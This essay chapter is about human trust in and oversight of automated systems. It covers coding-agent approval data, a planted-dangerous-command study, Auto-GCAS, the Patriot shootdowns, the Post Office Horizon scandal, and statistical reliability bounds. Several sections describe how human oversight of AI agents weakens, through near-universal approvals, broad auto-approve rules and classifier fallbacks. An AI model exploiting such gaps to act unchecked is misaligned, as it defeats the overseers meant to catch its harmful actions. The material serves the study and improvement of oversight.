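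Whether developers then build unsafe AI depends on the penalty for doing so. Suppose a developer earns 10 per round from a user, safety costs 2, and the penalty is 1. If users never check, a safe developer makes 8 per round and an unsafe one makes 9. If users always check and leave after one bad round, the unsafe developer makes 9 only once, an average of 0.9 per round over a ten-round game. With a penalty of 3, the unsafe developer would make 7 per round from users who never check, so safety would be more profitable even then.

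Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes. Users may widely adopt safe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or avoid AI while developers offer unsafe products. Widespread adoption of safe AI requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checking must be easy enough that users do it at least occasionally. The penalty alone is not enough because users who have given up on AI bring in no revenue, so a developer who pays for safety loses money.

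The laboratory experiments examined sudden failures after a run of successes, which cannot happen in the model because each developer is either safe or unsafe for the whole game. The model shows a different danger, which develops over time across groups of users and developers. If enough users stop checking and penalties are weak, a developer can profit from making the product worse.

### Approving what a coding agent does

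AI coding agents can record every approval, so researchers can study people's checking outside the laboratory. Claude Code used to ask by default for permission before acting, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

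Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Approving individual actions is only one way to supervise an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who moves from approving steps to watching the work may be just as attentive.

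The interruption rate is weak evidence that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. A turn may contain more actions when the agent doesn't stop for approval. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as beginners', their interruption rate of 9% per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than the beginners' 5%. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. Anthropic used its model to classify 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already received enough help in 7%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

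The two forms of supervision also protect against different things. A user who watches the agent can stop it from spending half an hour on the wrong approach, but may not react in time to stop a command that deletes a folder or sends a password to an outside server.

The comparison between new and experienced users also does not show how much any one person changed. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so users with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who found the agent unreliable, or disliked supervising it, had probably used it less or left. The rate of automatic approval could rise with experience partly because the figures for experienced users leave these people out. Manual approval was also the default, so some users may have switched when they found the setting, without trusting the agent any more than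 before.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

An approval rate of 97% does not show that people had stopped reading, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that the same product's users readily refuse some things. But users have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different design, than to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

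Many users had also set the agent to ask for permission less often. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Sixty-two per cent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

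Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents and found that careful people make such exceptions too. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This partly supports the idea that people change how they supervise, since these developers still inspected the result. But reviewing the code will not reveal whether the agent read a secret file while writing it.

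Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely than those who did not to report approving at least one type of action without close review. Knowing of the danger evidently did not make them careful, but the survey cannot show that it caused the lax review, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more requests. Approving actions without close review may also be the right policy when the actions are harmless.

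Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. In the checking rule, such a request lowers d, the chance of catching a harmful command, and may lengthen a proper check from seconds to minutes.

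### A planted dangerous command

To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's choice.

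Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. The mechanism predicts this decline, which is larger than anything in the life-support experiment.

However, growing carelessness can explain only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many may never have read the requests, or may not have understood them. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others. For example, someone who approves everything quickly could get through more requests.

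The setting probably made the testers less vigilant as well. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Under the checking rule, that gave them little reason to check. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than they would be at home. The study shows that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, and do so more often after many requests, but 13.6% is not an estimate of how often users catch one in their own work.

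Inattention also reduces the value of asking for permission. If the engineer in the earlier example caught 5% of harmful commands instead of half, reading them would be worthwhile only if more than one in 500 was harmful, compared with one in 5,000 before. In practice, a glance takes less time than a careful reading, but it also catches less.

Anthropic responded by replacing most requests with an automated check. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline during a session. From 14 August, the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change as well as a safety argument, because it sells the product and reports that people get more work done in the new mode.

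The new default will make later approval figures hard to compare with earlier ones, because users will no longer see the same requests. Users also now have to decide how far to trust the classifier, and they can become complacent about it too, because most will see it work far more often than they see it fail. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Someone who has approved nothing by hand for weeks will then have to judge a series of actions that the classifier flagged as suspicious. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

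### Losing the ability to check

Even an attentive operator needs the skill to recognise a failure and take over. According to *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to intervene when the automation fails.

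Manzey and colleagues' first experiment found a limited form of this effect. Students managed faults by hand, then with an aid, then by hand again. One group's aid only diagnosed faults, another's also listed the actions to take, and a third's carried out those actions once the student agreed. By the end, the first two groups had become better at controlling the system by hand, but the third had not. All the groups had become better at diagnosing faults. The students lost practice only in the part of the work that the machine had taken over, though a few hours in a laboratory may well understate what happens over years.

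A wrong aid can also make people do worse at a task than they would without it, even if they have lost no skill. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment with pilots who had to deal with ice on an aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots with either aid did better than pilots without one when the aid was right but worse when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action.

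However, people sometimes check more when more is automated. In another life-support experiment, some people had an aid that would act automatically unless they vetoed it. They spent more time checking its diagnoses, and coped better when it failed completely, than people who carried out the recommended actions themselves. But the aid gave them a fixed interval in which to object, so agreeing at once saved them no time, whereas the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment could save time by confirming the diagnosis quickly.

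Programmers worry about losing skills too. One of the 12 regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 12 were concerned about losing their own understanding of the code. These are self-reports, and neither study measured a decline.

A laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests why such a loss would matter. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the automatic tests provided. Python beginners found and fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that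 practice in supervising agents does not replace knowledge of the work itself. If delegation weakens that knowledge, users will catch fewer errors even if they read just as carefully.

### What restores checking

Warning people that an automated system can fail does little by itself to keep them checking it. Bahner and colleagues warned 23 participants that an automated aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid twice gave no alarm for a fault for about half of them, and worked perfectly for the rest. When the aid later missed a fault for the first time in the test, 80% of those who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures.

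When the aid missed another fault, the difference almost disappeared (22% against 18%). The first group had learned from one real failure to watch for missing alarms, which the warning had not taught them. But experiencing missed alarms did not teach people to question a diagnosis. When the aid raised an alarm and gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of all participants followed it, with little difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely when there was no alarm.

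This specificity may be reasonable, since one part of a system can be worse than another. But it means training has to include every important kind of failure, which is difficult when designers do not know all the ways a system can fail. It may also help reconcile these results with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In these small experiments, experiencing failures reduced particular errors but did not eliminate them.

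The effect of a failure may also wear off quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some of the agent's code failed the automatic tests, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from just six people, and overall, participants who had already seen a visible failure were no better at catching silent defects than those who had not.

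By contrast, the life-support students kept checking carefully through twenty successes after one early failure. The kind of failure may explain the difference. The students' aid had given them a confident but wrong diagnosis, which is a reason to verify later ones. The programmers saw the tests catch an error and explain it, which might even have encouraged them to rely on the tests. The students also knew which gauges to open, while the programmers had to work out for themselves how to look for a defect.

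Showing people the errors they missed might work better. Halfway through the programming study, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They caught 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. The study had no group that continued without seeing its results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants could not have relied on their own confidence to judge whether they had missed something, because they rated it at four or five out of five for 79% of the silent defects they missed.

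Designers can also have the system ask for attention less often. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. If a filter showed the user only the five most suspicious requests each day, and these included every harmful one, one in 20 would be harmful, and reading them would be worth much more effort. But any harmful request the filter missed would run without anyone seeing it.

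When actions can be undone, catching every mistake beforehand matters less. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo what they had done. If an engineer can restore a deleted folder for $20 instead of $2,000, spending 20 cents to read each command saves money only when more than one in 50 commands is harmful.

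## How organisations turn experience into authority

Many people who rely on an automated system at work did not choose to. When Anthropic made automatic checking the default in its coding agent, developers who had never compared the two modes began leaving approvals to a classifier. Someone else had weighed the evidence and chosen the default for them. Armies, airlines and post offices make such choices on a larger scale, usually over years.

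### From trial use to a standing rule

Suppose three engineers at a company try an AI agent on database migrations for a month. They volunteered, so they probably like such tools, and they read the agent's work closely because it is new. They learn first-hand how well the agent works, but only on the migrations they happened to try.

After using a system, people tell their colleagues about it. Its reputation spreads faster than direct experience of it, and people can easily count the same evidence several times. If thirty engineers say an agent is good at migrations, but all of them heard it from the same three colleagues, their agreement adds nothing to what those three saw. People are also more likely to talk about a dramatic rescue or disaster than about 200 uneventful uses.

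Next, a manager writes a procedure under which the agent does every migration unless an engineer asks for an exception. Delegation is now the default, and an engineer needs a reason to do a migration by hand. If she does one and it goes wrong, she will have to explain why she departed from the procedure, so she may delegate even if she privately trusts the agent less than herself. New staff learn the procedure without learning how narrow the trial was.

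A security team or an outside regulator certifies an agent by examining it and approving it for a stated use. Certification is meant to let people who know nothing about the agent rely on it. But it covers only the version and conditions the examiners looked at, and the people who rely on the approval may never read those conditions.

The last step is dependence. After some years nobody at the company can do a migration by hand, or the tools for it no longer work. The Royal Majesty's officers had Loran-C as a second source of position and neglected it. In February 2010 the US Coast Guard switched off most of the country's Loran-C signals, largely because navigators had moved to GPS. A crew that distrusted its GPS on the same voyage today could not use Loran-C instead. By this stage, you can tell almost nothing about how much people trust a system from how much they use it.

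### Trust in what one cannot inspect

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann used "trust" only for situations in which a person chooses one course over another and knows the choice may turn out badly. People have "confidence" when they don't consider alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. After a disappointment, someone who chose to trust may regret the choice, while someone who was confident blames something outside themselves. On this account, an organisation that removes the manual alternative turns its operators' trust into confidence, and they lose the habit of asking whether they chose well.

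Luhmann argued in *Trust and Power* (1979) that trust in a large system includes trust in its internal controls. A bank customer cannot audit the bank, so she relies on auditors. Relying on them is sensible as long as the controls work and someone outside the bank can tell when they don't.

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that people get their impression of technical systems they cannot understand at "access points", the places where they meet the system's human representatives. A nervous airline passenger who knows nothing about turbines watches the cabin crew and is reassured by their calm. The passenger can learn little about the turbines from that calm, which is partly a performance.

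Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, found that people near the centre of a technology may be less sure of it than its users. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, describes three groups. The people who produced the missiles' accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures were the most certain of them. Opponents of the programme, and supporters of rival technologies such as the bomber, were also doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because the middle group sits in a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge. MacKenzie sketched the curve from interviews and documents, without measuring anyone's certainty, so it is more useful for suggesting what to ask about a particular case than as a law.

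If the pattern is common, it matters for delegation, because managers who write procedures usually sit in the middle group.

### A system that takes the controls from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their bearings, or because a hard turn has drained the blood from their brain. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over to prevent this. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. The software locates the aircraft on a digital map and compares its projected path with the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

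Work on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System began in the 1980s, but F-16 squadrons got it only in 2014. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. Their main worry was that the system would interfere. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did more for their trust than anything else.

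The engineers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rate their anxiety. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull would clear the ground. The engineers then had to allow for every inaccuracy in the map, the sensors and the flight model within those 1.5 seconds. They also ranked the system's duties, with doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding the collision third.

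Senior leaders made the decision to install the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. According to Niedober and colleagues, a study for the Pentagon then found that ground-warning systems, which leave the recovery to the pilot, had not changed the rate of crashes into the ground, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery* that Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot physician, had found that an earlier analysis lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, and by 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software.

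Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so an order to install it could not guarantee its use. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer field study. Most had received the system well, and the researchers judged that they trusted it appropriately. Their trust developed with reliable performance, including reports of lives saved, and with what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. In *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* (Giardina, 2016), Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said that pilots had not liked the idea at first but had learned to appreciate it, and that the system did not interfere very often.

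Hardly any F-16 pilots could have learned from their own experience that the automatic ground collision avoidance system saves lives. The Air Force had credited it with four saves by May 2016, so at most one in 150 of the F-16s fitted with it had been through one. The other pilots had colleagues' stories, which were backed by good evidence. Shapiro tells of an instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, who watched a student's jet plunge from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet and then pull up. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student had regained consciousness or the system had acted, but the recording from the cockpit display settled the question. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved.

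The number of saves could rise without flying becoming safer. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, and Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground. Ho and colleagues also found that the cue could change how pilots fly. If pilots flew lower as a result, there would be more recoveries and therefore more saves. Crashes per flying hour would be a better measure, for the reason Mapes gave.

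Pilots in Ho and colleagues' study also tended to attribute the system's faults to hardware. This explanation may well be correct, and it protects their trust in the software, but a failed sensor can endanger a pilot as much as a software error can.

MacKenzie's trough is not clearly visible here. Niedober and colleagues report that the engineers withheld trust until the data came in and considered it unprofessional to do otherwise. But the test pilots and squadron pilots had the same attitude. The off switch may have helped, since it left each pilot with a decision to make. The U.S. Air Force also kept checking the system. Its *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026) requires units to report activations, so a bad one should reach somebody who can act on it. The favourable verdict warrants some caution because Lyons worked for the laboratory that had led the programme.

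### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March 2003 a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on, fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery and damaged its radar. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

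A Patriot battery's software tracks objects, classifies them and works out which to attack. An operator must order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The Tornado's destruction involved a human decision. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, apparently heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. According to the board, the classification criteria were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, the battery lacked its full communications equipment, and the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If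 they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

In the second case nobody intended to fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared, probably through electromagnetic interference, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

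Automatic operation had some justification. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. A largely automatic system made sense against a heavy missile attack, because people would react too slowly. The Army kept this arrangement against Iraq, although the Iraqi attacks were light and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 batteries. The board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody.

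Patriot's reputation had also been better than the evidence justified. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush announced that it had intercepted 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. The following year, Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Debris falls whether or not an interceptor has hit the warhead, so people on the ground could easily mistake a miss for a success.

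John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, investigated the human side of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that operational tests in the 1980s had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the Army did little to build this into training. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to follow the machine. MacKenzie's pattern fits Patriot better than Auto-GCAS, because the testers' doubts never reached the operators. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over engagements. Hawley thought that control would achieve little without much deeper expertise. The Tornado shootdown supports his view, because a person made the final decision to fire but had no better information than the software's classification.

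### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the Fujitsu-owned company ICL, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to use it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they cover it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon evidence, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself. Some went to prison. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

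People close to the software had doubts from the start. In 1998 an internal ICL task force severely criticised the code of the counter accounting program, and some members wanted to rewrite it, but the developers kept the program and patched it. Engineers later maintained a log of known errors. They could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

The sub-postmasters doubted Horizon for a different reason, as they knew what was in their tills. They worked with it every day and so were users in the ordinary sense, but they match MacKenzie's third group, the people at odds with the institution. The managers and prosecutors at headquarters were certain, though they used the figures without seeing the code or the tills. For a sub-postmaster, the access point was a telephone helpline. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having such problems,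 which kept them from pooling their evidence.

English law also gave computer records authority. Until 2000, prosecutors relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence to the contrary. To produce such evidence, a sub-postmaster needed records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

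Even a mostly reliable system can produce many false accusations under these conditions. Suppose that in a year ten sub-postmasters out of 10,000 steal from their branches, and software errors create false shortfalls in ten others. The accounts are right in 99.9% of branches, but half of the people with unexplained shortfalls are innocent. A manager who cites the 99.9% in court has not shown how likely it is that a sub-postmaster with a shortfall stole the money.

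Every case the Post Office won seemed to show that the software was reliable. Operators paid the money demanded or pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a charge of theft, and managers could count these outcomes as proof that the figures had been right. The organisation treated the software's failures as dishonesty by the operators, so it never recorded them as software failures.

In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches using Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Notes of the meeting included a warning that disclosing the bug could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster from Surrey, who was pregnant when she went to prison. In 2013 the Post Office's own lawyers advised that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew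 of. Yet the Post Office defended the system for six more years. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser compared its denials to maintaining that the earth is flat, and ruled that the original version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust".

The Post Office may have had less faith in its system than it claimed. The 2010 note suggests that some staff understood how damaging disclosure would be. Williams concluded that a number of employees knew, or should have known, that the system could be wrong, while the Post Office upheld the fiction that its data were always accurate. An organisation in that position has to defend criminal convictions as well as its software, and each new conviction makes admitting a fault more damaging.

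### When anomalies become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers and managers had followed their procedures and, through them, gradually come to accept a danger.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and their designers assumed that hot gas would never reach them. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights brought worse damage, they repeated these steps and accepted more damage. Each safe return became part of the case for the next launch. On the eve of Challenger's last flight, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching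 in the cold, but their managers overruled them. A joint failed on 28 January 1986, and seven people died.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. An organisation learns the wrong lesson from near misses when it records that nothing terrible happened but not that something can go wrong. Individuals do this too. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged a manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose mission had simply succeeded.

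Vaughan's idea of normalisation fits the Patriot case in part. The Army knew of misclassified tracks and kept the system in service without preparing crews for them, but it did not go through a long series of harmless wartime errors, each a little worse than the last. The Fujitsu engineers who logged errors, patched them and carried on behaved much as Vaughan describes. The Post Office behaved differently, because it denied that there was a problem, whereas NASA's engineers acknowledged the erosion and argued that it was tolerable. The idea does not apply to the officers of the Royal Majesty, who noticed no anomaly.

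The concept is easy to misuse in hindsight. Every complex system has anomalies, and an organisation cannot stop for all of them. Auto-GCAS's developers also learned from imperfect results and expanded what they let the software do. Unlike NASA, however, they had a limit tied to a tested mechanism. A recovery that came earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment failed the criterion, even if the pilot landed unharmed. Such a limit is harder to move when engineers set it before they see the results.

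### Who takes the blame

Organisations often respond to such disasters by requiring a human to supervise the system, and that person may get the blame without having had much control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

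In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but added that Uber had assessed its risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

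Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, so she was not purely a scapegoat. But Uber had given one person a task that the monitoring experiments of the 1990s had shown people do badly. Horizon's sub-postmasters had even less control, because they could neither inspect nor override the figures they had to pay for.

### Why oversight rules can fail

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbade fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the algorithm, and some demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. His experiment with Yiling Chen found that people could not judge a risk assessment's accuracy. He also argues that the policies make the use of flawed algorithms look legitimate, since an agency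 can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say.

The second objection would hold even if overseers caught some errors. An agency that would never have let an algorithm decide alone may adopt it because a human will check its output, and that person may catch one error in ten. Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that experiments support the planned form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

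A blanket rule that a human must approve every action could also do direct harm. Ground-warning systems in fighters left the recovery to the pilot, and pilots kept dying because they were unconscious or disoriented. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that insisting on human control is no longer an adequate way to make military AI trustworthy. They consider organisational trust the hardest part and arguably the most important, because it depends on command structures, training and careers. They give less guidance on how to stop an organisation from trusting too much, which was the problem in 2003.

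*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI agents that one organisation governs from agents that meet under rules several organisations share, and from agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company can appoint an overseer with power over its own agents, but if a supplier's agent misleads one of them, the overseer can stop only the company's agent. The paper also lists the risk that oversight becomes overloaded before people can step in.

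### The European duty, and the case for it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

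These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

Article 14 addresses some of Green's criticism by placing the first duty on the provider, which must supply a way to stop the system and an account of its limits, and so cannot leave everything to the person overseeing it. But making overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little, since a warning alone did not keep participants in Bahner and colleagues' study checking.

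Horizon is perhaps the best argument for such a duty. A sub-postmaster with a false shortfall needed somebody at the Post Office who had the authority to set the computer's figure aside and the records to judge whether to do so. That person would not have had to watch every transaction. Reviewing a disputed case is also easier than monitoring, because the reviewer knows from the complaint where to look. An overseer who would miss a rare error among 10,000 correct results might well find it when reviewing a complaint.

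A person can be worth keeping in an automated process even if they correct few errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, points out that lawmakers want humans involved for several purposes. A person can give reasons to someone who has lost a benefit, treat them with respect, or slow the process down enough for others to object. The paper argues that a law should state which purposes the person is meant to serve, because someone who explains decisions well may be useless at catching a fault in seconds.

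An organisation can test whether its overseers catch errors by planting known errors among the cases they review, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Article 14 does not require such a test or specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. A regulator that asked a company what share of the planted errors its overseers caught would know whether they were supervising the system or were only there to take the blame.

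## What a record of success can prove

The US Air Force's ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Statistics can quantify how much such a record proves if some assumptions hold.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and one use has no effect on the next. It works on a single use with probability 1 − p, so it works n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a long clean record would have to be. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that probability at 5%:

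(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, so clean a record would come up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say that p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. (This differs from a 95% probability that p is below 3/n, which would also depend on what one knew about the system beforehand.)

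| Clean uses | Highest failure rate the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Even after the testers' 1,670 recoveries, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in about 560. That is good enough for a system that intervenes when the plane would otherwise hit the ground. The same tests are much weaker evidence about unwanted interventions, which could happen on any flight. Even if none occurred on the 103 test flights, the true rate could be as high as one in about 34 flights.

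Trust can rise much faster than the evidence justifies. In the worked example from Guo and Yang's model, nine successes raised a person's trust from 0.50 to 0.82, but nine uses without a failure are compatible with a system that fails 28% of the time. A single failure also reduces trust more than it weakens the statistical evidence. With one failure in n uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a system with one failure in 1,600 uses has roughly the same bound as one with none in 1,000.

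### Targets beyond testing

An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the same formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is less strict than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

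Also in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways round the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

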